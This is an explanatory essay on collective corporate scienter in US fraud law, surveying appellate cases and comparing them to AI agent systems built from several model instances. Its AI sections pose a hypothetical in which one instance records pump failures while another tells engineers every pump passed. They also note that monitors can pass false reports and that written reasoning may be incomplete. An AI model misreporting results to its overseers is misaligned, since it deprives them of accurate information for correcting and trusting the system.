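# Collective Corporate Scienter and AI Systems Made of Many Agents

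## Fraudulent intent, corporate knowledge and the parts of an AI agent system

In US law, fraud requires a state of mind called scienter, which is an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness about the truth. It is clear enough what scienter means for a person, even when it is hard to prove, but a court needs a rule for deciding what a company knew and intended based on what its employees knew and intended. Collective corporate scienter is the most generous such rule to plaintiffs. It lets a court combine the knowledge or conduct of several employees, none of whom had the whole intent, and US courts disagree about whether to accept it. A similar difficulty arises with AI products in which several copies of a language model work together, since one copy may have a fact in its input while another writes the report to the people in charge.

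In a hypothetical case, a test engineer at a medical pump company finds that one pump in fifty stops without warning, and files the result. A press officer who has never seen the file announces that the pump passed every test, and investors buy shares because of the announcement. The company's own records show that the announcement is false, but the engineer told investors nothing and the press officer believed it was true. In a second case, two copies of a language model replace the two employees. One runs the tests and saves the failures to a file. The other receives only a message that testing has finished, and reports to the company's engineers that every pump passed. In the first case, the question is whether the company defrauded its investors. In the second, one question is whether the AI system deceived the engineers, and a separate question is whether the company knew of failures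 that only its software had recorded.

### Scienter, recklessness and imputation

Much of the US law on corporate scienter comes from investor suits under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission issued under that section. Investors must prove a material misstatement or omission, scienter, a connection to the purchase or sale of a security, reliance, and a loss caused by the misstatement or omission.

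The leading definition of scienter comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976). Leston Nay, the president of a small Chicago brokerage, took customers' money for high-yield "escrow" accounts that did not exist. After the scheme came out in 1968, his customers sued the brokerage's auditors. They argued that a proper audit would have uncovered Nay's rule that nobody else could open his mail, and that investigating the rule would have exposed him. They expressly did not accuse the auditors of fraud. The Court rejected the claim. It defined scienter as a "mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud" and held that negligence is not enough for damages under section 10(b). This makes it harder to argue for adding employees' knowledge together, because a company that could have learned the truth by asking its own staff, but didn't, looks at first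 much like those auditors.

The Court left open whether recklessness could suffice, and it has never answered. *Structural Scienter*, Erickson's 2024 note in the Columbia Law Review, reports that every federal appeals court to consider the point has said that it can, although the statute requires actual knowledge for forward-looking statements. Recklessness here usually means an extreme departure from ordinary care, where the speaker either knew of the danger of misleading people or must have known because it was so obvious. In *Makor Issues and Right v Tellabs Incorporated*, carried by Cetient, the Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, observed that these two conditions are really one, since a court infers the knowledge from the size of the danger. Someone who knows facts that point to a risk cannot ignore them and plead ignorance of the risk. The same court's *Steelworkers Pension v. Baxter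 Int'l Inc* states the standard more briefly as knowledge that the statement is false or reckless disregard of a substantial risk that it is.

Some cases avoid this problem because the speaker was reckless. If the press officer announced perfect test results after seeing clear signs of trouble and chose not to ask anyone in testing, he may have scienter himself, and a court would not need to rely on what the engineer knew.

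A company has no mind of its own, so courts use imputation, which means treating an employee's knowledge or intent as the company's. Imputation comes from agency law, the body of rules on when one person answers for another. Erickson notes that it already covered shipowners and their crews by the late seventeenth century, and that in 1909 the Supreme Court first clearly held a corporation liable for a crime that requires intent. Imputation is easy when the employee who made a false statement also knew the truth. The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on what happens when one employee made the statement and another knew the truth, and the appeals courts have reached different answers.

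### The complaint has to do most of the work

Nearly all of that disagreement concerns what investors must write in a complaint. Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act in 1995 to discourage suits that lawyers filed mainly to extract a settlement after a share price fell. The Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires investors to set out, for each false statement, particular facts that give rise to a "strong inference" that the defendant had the required state of mind. If they fail and the defendant moves to dismiss, the judge must dismiss the case. The Act also freezes discovery while that motion is pending, with narrow exceptions. Discovery is the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents, so investors have to show who inside the company knew what before they can demand its internal e-mails.

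The Act treats each defendant's state of mind separately, and at trial a defendant can insist that the jury answer a written question about it. Under the U.S. Code, though, investors suing a credit rating agency need only allege facts that raise a strong inference that it knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security it rated or to get its facts verified. An agency could plausibly breach this duty to investigate without any one analyst knowing that the rating was wrong.

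Congress did not define a "strong" inference of scienter, but the Supreme Court did in 2007 in *Tellabs v. Makor*. Shareholders of Tellabs, which made equipment for fibre-optic networks, alleged that its chief executive, Richard Notebaert, had told the market that demand for the main product was growing when he knew it was falling. The shares later fell from a high of $67 to $15.87. The shareholders' complaint drew on 27 confidential sources and satisfied the Seventh Circuit, which asked only whether a reasonable person could infer fraudulent intent from the facts alleged. The Supreme Court set a stricter test. A judge must take the alleged facts as true, read them together, and compare the possible explanations. The inference of scienter must be cogent and at least as compelling as any innocent explanation of the same facts.

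The majority lets a cogent complaint through when the guilty explanation is at least as strong as the best innocent one. Justice Antonin Scalia would have required it to be stronger. If a jade falcon vanishes from a room that only A and B could enter, he wrote, nobody would say there is a strong inference that B took it. The majority replied that the falcon's owner and the police would find the inference strong enough to investigate. Scalia doubted that the difference between the tests would often matter, and he was probably right, because exact ties must be rare.

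Comparing the guilty and innocent explanations matters a great deal when knowledge is scattered. In the falcon example there was a theft and the question is who committed it, but in the pump case it is unclear whether anyone intended fraud at all. It is easy to believe that nobody in a large organisation put the pieces together. Investors have to show that fraud is at least as convincing an explanation, using facts gathered from outside the organisation.

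If they succeed, the case usually settles. By the count that Erickson cites, investors had filed 6,550 securities class actions between 1996 and early 2024, of which 5,980 had ended in dismissal or settlement and nine had gone to a verdict. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Securities Fraud Jury Verdicts Test High-Stakes Strategy* (2026) gives a higher figure, about 22 verdicts in roughly 7,500 cases. Only three of those verdicts came in 2026, too few to explain the difference, so the two counts presumably include different things. By either count, fewer than one case in three hundred reaches a verdict. Appeals courts open to collective scienter have therefore usually said only that a complaint might survive on that basis. Courts have had almost no chance to learn whether a jury would find that a company intended fraud based on what several innocent employees collectively knew.

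### Two kinds of combination

Lawyers use "collective scienter" for two operations, which Erickson separates. One joins one employee's state of mind to another employee's conduct. In the pump case, for example, the press officer made the false announcement, and the engineer knew it was false or would have known if she had read it. The engineer had all the relevant facts but no connection to the announcement.

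The other operation combines pieces of knowledge held by different people. Suppose three regional managers each know that a different large customer has cancelled. One cancellation would leave the published sales figures roughly right, but three make them badly wrong, and no manager knows about the other two. Nobody in the company knows that the figures are false, and that knowledge exists only once a court later combines what each manager knew.

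It is much harder to find intent in the second kind. An engineer who knows about failing pumps and watches the company say otherwise may have had a chance to speak up, and an investigator can ask why she did not, but the regional managers had nothing to speak up about. Combining their three innocent beliefs gives a fuller picture of the market, but it is hard to see how it gives anyone a purpose to deceive. Defenders of aggregation have to say either that the company should be held responsible for failing to combine the beliefs, which sounds like negligence, or that it arranged for nobody to combine them, which is a claim about the people who made that arrangement.

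### What is inside an agent system

An agent system is an AI product built from one or more language models and the software, tools, memory and monitors around them. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites products from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in which one user instruction can start a team of sub-agents, and describes this as routine in commercial developer tools by 2026.

The basic unit is the instance, one running copy of a model. Copies of the same model share all their training but differ in context, meaning the instructions, messages and tool results each copy has received for the job at hand. Each instance can access its own context but not another's. An instance that assigns work to others is an orchestrator, and the instances it directs are sub-agents. The scaffolding is ordinary software that calls the model, carries text between instances and gives them tools.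 A memory store is a file or database where instances leave text for later ones. A monitor is a model or program that checks an agent's actions or its written reasoning (the text a model produces while working something out) and can raise an alert. The overseer is the developer, operator or evaluator to whom the system reports.

Designs vary, but a common arrangement looks like this:

| Part | What reaches it | What usually does not |
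| --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-agent | Its assignment and the results of its own tool calls | The user's full request; other sub-agents' work |
| Orchestrator | The user's request and the sub-agents' summaries | The raw results behind the summaries |
| Scaffolding | All the text it carries | The meaning of that text |
| Memory store | Whatever an instance saves | Anything an instance leaves out |
| Monitor | The actions or reasoning that developers send to it | Activity outside that feed; often the facts needed to check a claim |
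| Overseer | The final report and any alerts | Logs and files that nobody opens |

An AI agent system can lose facts wherever one part passes information to another. A sub-agent can record 14 failures and then write a summary that mentions only the completed run. Scaffolding that trims a long log to its last hundred lines can cut the failures even if no model wrote anything false. The orchestrator may have permission to open the file that lists the failures but never open it. A monitor that checks only for dangerous commands will pass a false sentence in a report.

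Both kinds of combination have counterparts in agent systems. In the pump example, one instance had the failures in its context and another wrote the report. For the additive kind, imagine three sub-agents that each test one component and each find a small error within tolerance, where only the total shows that the pump is unsafe. An investigator of an agent system has one advantage over a court, because the investigator can read exactly what text each instance had if the operator kept the logs. Access to the text doesn't establish that it influenced what the instance wrote. Written reasoning is only partial evidence of that influence, because it may not be a complete account of how the model arrived at its output.

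### A finding about something nobody can sue

An AI system cannot be a defendant in a fraud case. Mukherjee and Chang explain that current US law treats it as property, with no rights or duties of its own, and Idaho and Utah have statutes that deny AI personhood. A corporation is also artificial, but the law treats it as a person that can sue and be sued, so the question of its scienter arises.

That leaves the people around the system, who may be hard to hold liable. In an example from the same article, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI starts several subordinate agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. None of the agents can be sued, and the user's general request doesn't show that they knew about the copying. Roman law faced a similar problem with slaves, who had no legal personality. Creditors who had dealt with a slave could sue the master, in full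 if the slave had acted on the master's orders and otherwise up to the value of the fund the slave managed. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to use an AI system's observable features, such as how it pursues goals and what safeguards it has, as evidence about the humans who built and deployed it. A short legal blog post, *Can AI Act With Scienter?*, takes a similar approach to securities law. It suggests that if a company uses AI to draft a disclosure that proves false, the question may be whether using AI for that job was reckless.

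It can still matter whether the system deceived its overseers. When a dog bites a child, the owner is the defendant, but the court has to find out what the dog did. Similarly, a statute might require a developer to report any case in which its system deceived the people supervising it. A customer's contract might allow cancellation if the system deceived them, or several laboratories might agree to withdraw a system that did. Somebody then has to decide, as a question of fact, whether the deception happened. Deception is harder to establish than a bite because it ordinarily implies something like intent, and whoever drafts such a provision has to choose what to use in place of intent for a system with several parts.

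The answer would not establish what the company knew. If investigators conclude that the two-copy system did deceive the pump company's engineers, the company may have known nothing, since its own staff were misled. Suppose instead that the system's report was a plain error, and that a manager who had read the failure file forwarded the report to investors anyway. Then the system deceived nobody, and the company faces an ordinary fraud case in which one person had the whole intent.

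## Court decisions that combine what several employees knew

The leading American decision on adding up employees' knowledge is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a criminal case about unreported cash transactions decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. Federal law required banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within fifteen days. A bank that wilfully failed to report committed a felony if the failure was part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in a year. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough, a regular customer at one branch, handed a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in one bundle of cash. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, shortly after a grand jury subpoena arrived.

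Prosecutors charged the bank, McDonough and two former head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy. The jury convicted the bank on all 31 remaining counts but acquitted McDonough and both tellers. The trial judge had separated two questions in her instructions to the jury, so the bank's guilt may not have been purely collective, even though the verdicts make it look that way.

She told the jury that the bank knew about the reporting duty if any one employee, acting within the scope of the job, knew that a withdrawal using several cheques could be reportable. The bank also knew if one employee knew one part of the rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest. The jurors could therefore add up employees' knowledge of a legal requirement, which a bank is supposed to teach its staff. The bank objected that this let them convict it for nothing worse than poor internal communications.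 Bownes disagreed. He reasoned that large companies divide their work and knowledge into small components, and that the company's knowledge of an operation is the sum of those components, even if the people running one don't know what the people running another are doing. This was a holding, because the bank had challenged the instruction and the conviction could stand only if the challenge failed.

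To convict, the jury had to find that the bank acted wilfully as well as with knowledge. The judge gave jurors no way to combine several employees' partial states of mind into wilfulness. They had to find either that one employee had wilfully failed to file or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. She told them to judge that indifference by the bank's efforts to inform and check on its staff and by its response to warnings.

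Prosecutors had evidence for both. A teller, Simona Wong, testified that Murphy knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because he was "a good customer". Branch managers and head tellers had been instructed in a May 1983 memo to count a customer's same-day transactions together, and an auditor had discussed the duty with Murphy and Orlandella. Staff guessed that McDonough was a bookmaker and suspected that he was splitting his withdrawals to avoid the reports. On this evidence, a jury could have convicted the bank without combining different employees' knowledge. Juries don't give reasons, so we can't tell whether this one did. The tellers' acquittals are only weak evidence that the jury needed to combine employees' knowledge to convict the bank, because jurors may have been reluctant to convict two employees personally.

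### Why a duty to report is easier

The law required the bank itself to report, and the offence was failing to file a report, which didn't depend on anyone making a false statement. If the necessary information was somewhere in the bank, the bank was expected to combine it in time to report, so leaving it scattered among employees was close to the offence itself.

Fraud requires a deceptive statement and an accompanying state of mind. Suppose a regulator required the pump company from the earlier example to report any failure rate above one percent. The engineer's file would put the company in breach even if the press officer had never seen it. But investors who sue over the press officer's announcement must also show scienter. Combining the engineer's knowledge with the press officer's words shows only that the announcement was false and that the company could have found this out, which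 is not enough under *Hochfelder*.

Investors can reply that flagrant indifference is close to recklessness. A company that took no care over whether its announcements were true might seem as blameworthy as the bank. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on the indifference, which investors would have to prove separately, as the prosecutors did. Bownes also relied on Supreme Court decisions that allow "wilful" in regulatory statutes to mean disregard for the statute and indifference to its requirements. Those decisions did not concern fraud. *Bank of New England* is therefore good authority for adding up what employees know, but much weaker authority for inferring an intent to deceive from the total.

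### The tyre case

The Sixth Circuit issued the securities decision that goes furthest towards combining what several employees knew. It concerned Bridgestone, a Japanese tyre maker that owned Firestone. Firestone's ATX tyres came fitted to Ford's Explorer, and the tread on some of them peeled away from the steel belts underneath. According to the investors' complaint, these failures had caused over 2,200 rollover accidents and about 174 deaths by 2000.

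The companies had meanwhile made a series of reassuring statements. Oberdorfer (2005), in *City of Monroe Employees Retirement System v. Bridgestone Corporation*, dismissed most of them, such as Firestone's "full confidence" in its tyres, as too vague to matter to investors. One of the three that survived was in a press release of 1 August 2000, in which Firestone claimed that "the objective data clearly reinforces our belief that these are high-quality, safe tires". Eight days later it recalled 6.5 million of them. The other two were implied statements in Bridgestone's annual report for 1999. Bridgestone set out accounting policies under which it would disclose probable losses, but disclosed none from the tyres. The court read this as assuring investors that the tyre claims had caused no material losses and that no serious damage to the Firestone business was expected.

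Firestone had plenty of objective data, much of it unfavourable. In three sets of tests in 1996, 18 of 129 tyres failed, then 31 of 229, then 8 of 18. Tread separations in one model rose by 194 percent between 1998 and 1999. The judges compared the press release with the data that Firestone as a whole knew or had available. They did not ask who wrote the release or what that person had read, and they did not say whether any one person at Firestone knew all of the data. They also went through a list of nine signs of scienter from an earlier case, including gaps between internal reports and public statements. They found five of the signs and a close equivalent of a sixth, the quick and secret settlement of related claims. This was enough for a strong inference that Firestone had been at least reckless.

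On the claim that Bridgestone had concealed actual losses, the court did identify a person who knew, Masatoshi Ono, who was an executive vice-president of Bridgestone and the chief executive of Firestone. Firestone's former head of quality testified that Ono and other managers met at least quarterly from 1997 to 1999 and discussed the tyre claims and lawsuits. The court treated Ono's knowledge as Bridgestone's, but dismissed the claim against Ono because nobody had alleged that he drafted, reviewed or approved the annual report. Oberdorfer conceded in a footnote that this might look incongruous. He explained that an officer's knowledge can be attributed to the company, but that the officer generally isn't liable for what the company does without independent evidence.

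As in the pump case, one person had the knowledge and others made the statement. Here Ono had the knowledge, and the complaint did not identify the people who made the statement. The claim against Bridgestone went forward on that basis, so the court's use of Ono's knowledge was a holding. Oberdorfer did little to justify it. He cited a treatise and a decision from another appeals court for the rule that an officer's knowledge counts as the company's, but did not discuss whether the rule should apply when somebody else was speaking.

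The court may not have needed to combine what several employees knew to reach its ruling on the press release. According to the same testimony, Firestone's public relations department took part in the quarterly meetings, so it is quite likely that someone who had heard about the claims also helped prepare the release. A ruling on that ground would have been harder to attack.

No jury considered the theory. The parties settled in September 2007, before the judge had decided whether investors abroad could join the class, according to Jones Day (2009), one of the defence law firms. In *Omnicare*, the Sixth Circuit later narrowed the broad reading of *Bridgestone*. The law firm Miller Canfield reports that the court called its approach a middle ground.

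### A million cars that nobody sold

Three other appeals courts wrote about corporate scienter in 2008, and the later two both quoted an example from the first, the Seventh Circuit. The Tellabs litigation had returned to that court after the Supreme Court set the test for a strong inference. In *Makor Issues & Right v. Tellabs Incorporated*, Posner (2008) asked readers to suppose that General Motors announced it had sold one million SUVs in 2006, when it had sold none. Posner thought there would be a strong inference of corporate scienter even if investors had no idea who was behind the announcement, because a claim that dramatic would have needed approval from officials who knew enough about the company to know it was false.

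Other courts have since cited this as an example of collective scienter, but Posner's inference is about an individual. General Motors is so unlikely to have published that number without anyone senior noticing that a judge can infer that at least one official approved it knowing it was false. This is the anonymous fraudster approach, under which a plaintiff need not name the guilty employee if the facts strongly suggest that there was one.

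The difference between the anonymous fraudster approach and collective scienter would matter after discovery. The e-mails and testimony might prove that everyone who approved the announcement honestly believed it, because a software fault had copied a production target into the sales column. The investors would then lose under the anonymous fraudster approach, because the person whose existence they inferred did not exist. Under collective scienter they could still win, by combining the executives' announcement with the sales staff's knowledge that they had sold nothing.

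The rest of Posner's opinion leaves little doubt about which approach he meant, because he endorsed the Fifth Circuit's rule that courts should look at the officials behind a statement and not at everything the staff collectively know. He wrote that there is no corporate scienter if a clerk accidentally overstates the company's earnings and executives carelessly repeat the figure in public, because routinely imputing the clerk's mistake would give the company a state of mind that none of its employees had. Even a deliberate lie by a junior employee does not give the company scienter if he tells it to cover up his own embezzlement, because he isn't acting on the company's behalf.

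He wrote that judges on a panel who all agree on the result have a collective intent, even if some of them disagree with parts of the opinion. But each of those judges intends the result, whereas none of the three regional managers in the earlier example intended to mislead anyone.

The shareholders in the Tellabs case could also point to a named person with the whole intent, and their suit went ahead. More than half the company's sales came from one switching system, and its largest customer had just halved its orders for that system. Tellabs had shipped so many unordered units that it needed extra storage space for the returns. Notebaert, the chief executive, had made almost all of the false statements, and Posner found it exceedingly unlikely that he didn't know about the problems.

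### Bonds backed by bad loans

Five months later, in *Teamsters Local 445 Freight Division Pension Fund v. Dynex Capital Inc* (2008), the Second Circuit, in New York, considered a complaint that identified no such person. The case concerned bonds that Merit, a subsidiary of Dynex, had issued in 1999, backed by its loans to buyers of manufactured homes. The share of Merit's borrowers who were behind on their payments rose from 1.35 percent in August 1999 to 5.01 percent by November 2001, and some of the bonds eventually lost as much as 85 percent of their value. A pension fund that had bought about $450,000 worth of the bonds alleged that the companies had misled investors about the cause. The fund blamed the loans themselves, alleging that Dynex had openly told dealers it would buy "bad paper".

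The trial judge thought the fund's complaint described recklessness by the companies but not by any officer. It did not show that the president of either company had seen a report revealing the bad lending. The judge dismissed the claims against both presidents, kept the claims against the companies, and allowed an immediate appeal. The Southern District of New York later explained that judges in the circuit disagreed about whether a claim against a company could survive if the complaint did not describe a reckless officer.

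The Second Circuit decided that investors can plead a company's scienter without successfully pleading scienter against a named officer, and it quoted the General Motors example to show why. They must still raise a strong inference that someone whose intent counts as the company's had scienter. To win at trial, they would have to prove that an agent of the company committed a culpable act with scienter. The companies had argued that letting the claims proceed would endorse collective scienter, an intent that belonged to the company but to none of its agents. The court thought they had confused what a complaint must allege with what investors must prove to establish liability.

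The fund's complaint still failed. It relied on raw collection data and identified no report that would have shown the people making the statements that the lending was to blame. Those people may have had no reason to believe that employees were systematically ignoring the lending guidelines. The motive the fund suggested, a wish to look profitable, applies to almost every company. The court sent the case back and allowed the fund to try again.

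Readers interpreted the Dynex decision in opposite ways. Haas, a lawyer at the firm that had defended Dynex, titled his piece *Second Circuit Rejects Collective Scienter Theory*. Before the end of the year, investors in California were citing the decision as having adopted collective scienter. Haas was closer to right about liability, since the court required a guilty agent, but the investors were right that they might not have to name that agent.

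Whether the court's answer counts as a holding is also debatable, because the complaint would have failed under either rule. But the court had taken the appeal to settle which rule applied, and the trial judge described the answer as a holding when the case came back to him. The Second Circuit's later decision in *Jackson* narrowed the opening.

### A warranty that covered every law

The Californian investors had sued over InVision Technologies, which made machines that screen airport luggage for explosives. In March 2004 InVision announced a merger with General Electric and attached the sixty-page agreement to its annual report. InVision warranted in the agreement that it complied in all material respects with all laws, including the rules on keeping proper books. Wallace (2008), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Glazer Capital Management v. Magistri*, explained that InVision had in fact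 paid sales agents in China, the Philippines and Thailand, knowing that the agents would probably use the money for improper payments to officials, and had recorded the payments improperly. The shares fell by more than six dollars when InVision disclosed possible violations that July.

David Pillor, the senior vice-president for sales, and another sales manager had approved the payments. Sergio Magistri, the chief executive, had signed the agreement, but the investors had no direct evidence that he knew about the payments. They offered several reasons to infer that he did, and Wallace rejected each. Magistri had certified that the company's controls were designed to bring important information to him, but Wallace held that such a certificate suggests scienter only if the signer was severely reckless in giving it. General Electric had found the violations fairly early in its own checks, but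 this showed at most that Magistri should have known.

That left collective scienter, and the court declined to decide whether to adopt it. Wallace pointed out that, because the warranty covered all laws, the theory would give InVision scienter whenever any employee knew that the company was breaking any law. The court held that the investors had to show that the people who made such statements had scienter, so evidence of what Pillor knew would not help. Wallace limited this holding to the nature and context of these warranties.

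Plaintiffs like to cite a remark Wallace made in passing, that if a company's statements were important enough and false enough, a court might strongly infer that at least some officials knew, as in the General Motors example. This inference again assumes a guilty official, though one the plaintiff hasn't named. It would have been weak in InVision's case anyway, because people who arrange bribes tend to hide them even from colleagues, and the executive who approved these payments earned most of his pay from sales commissions. A chief executive would be much more likely to notice that his company had sold no cars.

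In settlements with the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, InVision had also admitted that the company was aware of a high probability that its agents were paying officials, which counts as knowledge under the law on foreign bribery. Wallace held that this admission did not support the conclusion that Magistri knew, and the fraud claim failed. The same company could therefore know about probable bribes under one statute and lack scienter under another when it warranted that its conduct was lawful.

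### Little has turned on the theory

Of these four securities decisions, only *Bridgestone* let a claim proceed by combining one person's knowledge with a statement that other people made. None held that investors can establish an intent to deceive by combining pieces of knowledge that were each innocent. Wallace quotes a remark that comes closer to that idea, from a 1995 dispute between Caterpillar and its insurer. The Seventh Circuit said there that a company might conceivably be liable when no individual was, if a case depended on its employees' collective scienter, but it did not have to decide whether such a case exists.

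The Ninth Circuit's position was unsettled both before and after *Glazer*. In another insurance dispute in 1995, it had found no case law supporting an independent theory of collective scienter. A California trial court later read this as a rejection of the theory, but Wallace corrected that reading, saying the Ninth Circuit had not ruled the theory out. In 2022 a Ninth Circuit panel expressed doubt about collective scienter in a suit against the software company Zendesk. Erickson reports that, as of 2024, the Second and Ninth Circuits had both signalled openness to the theory, but neither had relied on it to let a complaint survive a motion to dismiss.

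## Court decisions that require one person with the whole intent

The main authority against combining employees' knowledge is *Southland Securities Corporation v. Inspire Insurance Solutions Inc* (2004), decided by the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. INSpire sold software and outsourcing services to property insurers. Its investors alleged that in 1998 and 1999 the company and its officers had praised the software despite critical flaws and had overstated revenue.

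The investors wanted the court to presume that INSpire's top officers had jointly written its reports and press releases, so that each officer could be held responsible for all of them. Lawyers call this group pleading. Judge Garwood refused because Congress had required investors to plead facts about "the defendant", which he took to mean each defendant separately. An officer can be held responsible for an unsigned document only if the complaint connects him to it, for example by describing his part in drafting it.

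The court readily treated the filings and the officers' statements as INSpire's own. Garwood held that a court deciding whether INSpire had made them with scienter should look at the people who made, issued, ordered or approved each statement, or who supplied information or language for it. Under this respondeat superior approach, the court should not look "generally to the collective knowledge of all the corporation's officers and employees".

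Garwood relied on the common law of fraud, which requires that someone who makes or causes the misrepresentation actually have the guilty state of mind. Agency law can then make the company liable for that person's fraud, but it can't make one employee dishonest because another knew the truth. He cited a California decision under which it is not enough for one officer to make a false statement that another knows is false, a situation almost exactly like the pump case.

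The list also includes people who aren't executives. Suppose the test engineer had told the press officer in a summary that every pump passed, knowing that he would publish it. Her intent would count as the company's even though she was junior and never dealt with investors.

*Southland* has been very influential even though it did not involve scattered knowledge. The complaint did not allege that anyone other than the named officers had acted with scienter, so there was no one else's knowledge to pool with theirs. Grabill reports in *Southland Securities Corp. v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* that the court revived a narrow part of the claims against the company and its chief executive, George Dunham. Garwood also relied on the Ninth Circuit's 1995 remark about collective scienter, which that court later qualified in *Glazer*. His common-law argument, which is the stronger part of the opinion,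 doesn't depend on that remark.

In a footnote, Garwood cited for comparison a New York trial judge's view that investors might also succeed by showing that management recklessly failed to set up a procedure for getting correct information to the market. Garwood did not adopt this view. It wouldn't require a court to combine different people's knowledge, because the managers themselves would have been reckless.

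### A pool of information

The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government need not prove a specific intent to defraud. The D.C. Circuit also rejected collective knowledge under this Act, in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), although the theory ought to have a better chance here than in a securities case.

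Science Applications, or SAIC, had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 1992 on standards for recycling contaminated material from nuclear facilities. It promised to avoid other work that might bias its advice, and to disclose any conflict of interest. It also worked for two contractors on a clean-up that involved recycling such material, at a government site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. One of its vice-presidents was on the board of a trade association that campaigned for national recycling standards.

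A jury found that SAIC had knowingly submitted sixty false claims and made seventeen false statements. After the judge tripled the damages and added penalties, the company owed about $6.5 million. The jury awarded $78 for the breach of contract, so nearly all the money depended on the finding that SAIC had acted knowingly.

The trial judge had told jurors to treat employees' knowledge "as if it was added together and combined into one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of false claims, jurors could find that SAIC had the same picture and acted knowingly. Judge Tatel, writing for the appeals court, objected that this allowed a finding of fraud even if nobody at SAIC knew, or was reckless in not knowing, about both the commission's contract and the conflicting work. The jury could reach that finding even if the company had taken reasonable steps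 to look for conflicts, so an ordinary failure of communication would be enough to triple the damages.

The government relied on *Bank of New England*, but Tatel gave two reasons for not following it. One was that the proof of intent in that case had depended on the wrongful intent of specific employees. This is only partly right, because the jury was also allowed to convict the bank for flagrant organisational indifference.

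His other reason is more convincing. The Boston judges had allowed pooling so that companies could not escape liability by dividing knowledge into small pieces. Congress had already addressed that danger by making the False Claims Act cover deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. If a contractor's structure kept it from learning the facts that made its claims false, the government can use that structure to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard.

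The SAIC opinion leaves more room for collective fault than the result suggests. Tatel wrote that jurors could have found SAIC reckless from evidence about its "systems and structure", but did not say that any one person must have been reckless in designing them. The government can't prove fraud by combining what different employees innocently knew, but it may be able to show that a company organised itself recklessly. Investors could try the same argument, though they would still have to connect the recklessness to a particular false statement.

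The court ordered a new trial even though a properly instructed jury could have reached the same verdict. Some employees apparently knew about both the conflict rules and the other clients. But government lawyers had argued the collective theory in closing, and the judges could not say with fair assurance that the theory had not swayed the jury.

### The Sixth Circuit's middle ground

The Sixth Circuit's *In re Omnicare, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2014) falls between *Southland* and the same court's earlier decision in *Bridgestone*. Judge Moore reasoned that a strict respondeat superior rule like *Southland*'s could let a company tacitly encourage lawbreaking or keep bad news from the people who speak for it. She also reasoned that *Bridgestone*, read broadly, could make a company liable for a statement about a product because a junior employee in another country knew it was false.

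Moore adopted a rule from a 2006 law review article by Patricia Abril and Ann Morales Olazábal. It makes three groups of people relevant to the company's scienter:

- the individual who made the false statement;
- anyone who authorised, requested, prepared, reviewed or approved it beforehand, or who furnished information for it;
- any senior manager or director who ratified, recklessly disregarded or tolerated it afterwards.

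The last group makes this the high managerial agent approach. It also preserves the result in *Bridgestone*, where Firestone's chief executive had the knowledge. Moore left out the article's fourth category, the corporation itself, as "highly theoretical", although it was the only category that did not depend on an individual's state of mind.

Omnicare supplied medicines to elderly patients across the United States. In its annual reports from 2007 to 2010, the company said it believed it was complying with the law in all material respects. John Stone, the vice-president for internal audit, had run audits that, according to the complaint, found widespread false billing of the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid. He alleged he had taken results to the chief executive, Joel Gemunder, who told him to start looking for another job.

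Because the statements expressed a belief about legal compliance, the investors had to show actual knowledge that they were false. They failed to show this for Gemunder because the complaint did not describe what Stone had told him. The court attributed Stone's knowledge to Omnicare because he had furnished information for the reports and was potentially a high managerial agent. The chief operating officer, Pat Keefe, had commissioned one of the audits, but his rank alone was not enough to attribute his knowledge to the company, and the investors did not allege that he had helped write the annual reports or had learned the relevant results.

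Even with Stone's knowledge, the investors lost, because Moore treated what a company knows and what it intends as separate questions. The audits did conflict with the annual reports, but a long time had passed between the statements and the disclosure of the audits, Omnicare had fought Stone's whistleblower suit instead of settling quickly, and the only motive alleged in the complaint was a general wish to go on being paid. The result also seems right because Stone was the employee who had tried to bring the problems to light, so it would be strange to base an intent to hide them on his knowledge.

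Moore called the listed people's states of mind "probative" but did not explicitly say that one of them must have the whole intent. However, she said that the rule protects a company when one person unknowingly makes a false statement and someone unconnected with the statement knows the truth.

The Sixth Circuit may have since narrowed this approach. A&O Shearman's *Sixth Circuit Holds That An Employee's State Of Mind Cannot Be Imputed* (2016) describes a later case against General Cable. The law firm reads the decision to mean that an executive's knowledge normally counts as the company's, but her intent counts only if she makes a public misstatement herself. Investors would then have to show that someone who made a misstatement had the intent. That fits poorly with Moore's third group, whose members need not have spoken.

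### Employees who knew about the gowns

After *Dynex*, investors in the Second Circuit could hope to sue a company without naming the guilty person. *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), a suit over the MicroCool surgical gown, showed how much they still had to plead. An investor alleged that two companies had misled shareholders about the gown's quality and its ability to prevent infection. He had better evidence than most investors can get before discovery, because three employees had testified in another case that the gown's compliance problems were "well known" inside the companies.

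According to the law firm Proskauer, the court accepted that the guilty mind could belong to an officer or director who helped issue a false statement without being the speaker. But the complaint provided "no connective tissue" between the three employees and the statements to investors, and it did not allege that any of the employees had helped draft or review them.

The chief executive was the obvious link between the employees' knowledge and the company, because their warnings had allegedly reached him and a chief executive's state of mind usually counts as the company's. But the trial judge had found the complaint too vague about what the chief executive had been told, and the investor did not appeal that ruling. The investor also argued that senior managers must have known about the problems because the gown was a key product. The court rejected that argument as well (Justia, *Jackson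 v. Abernathy*, 2020).

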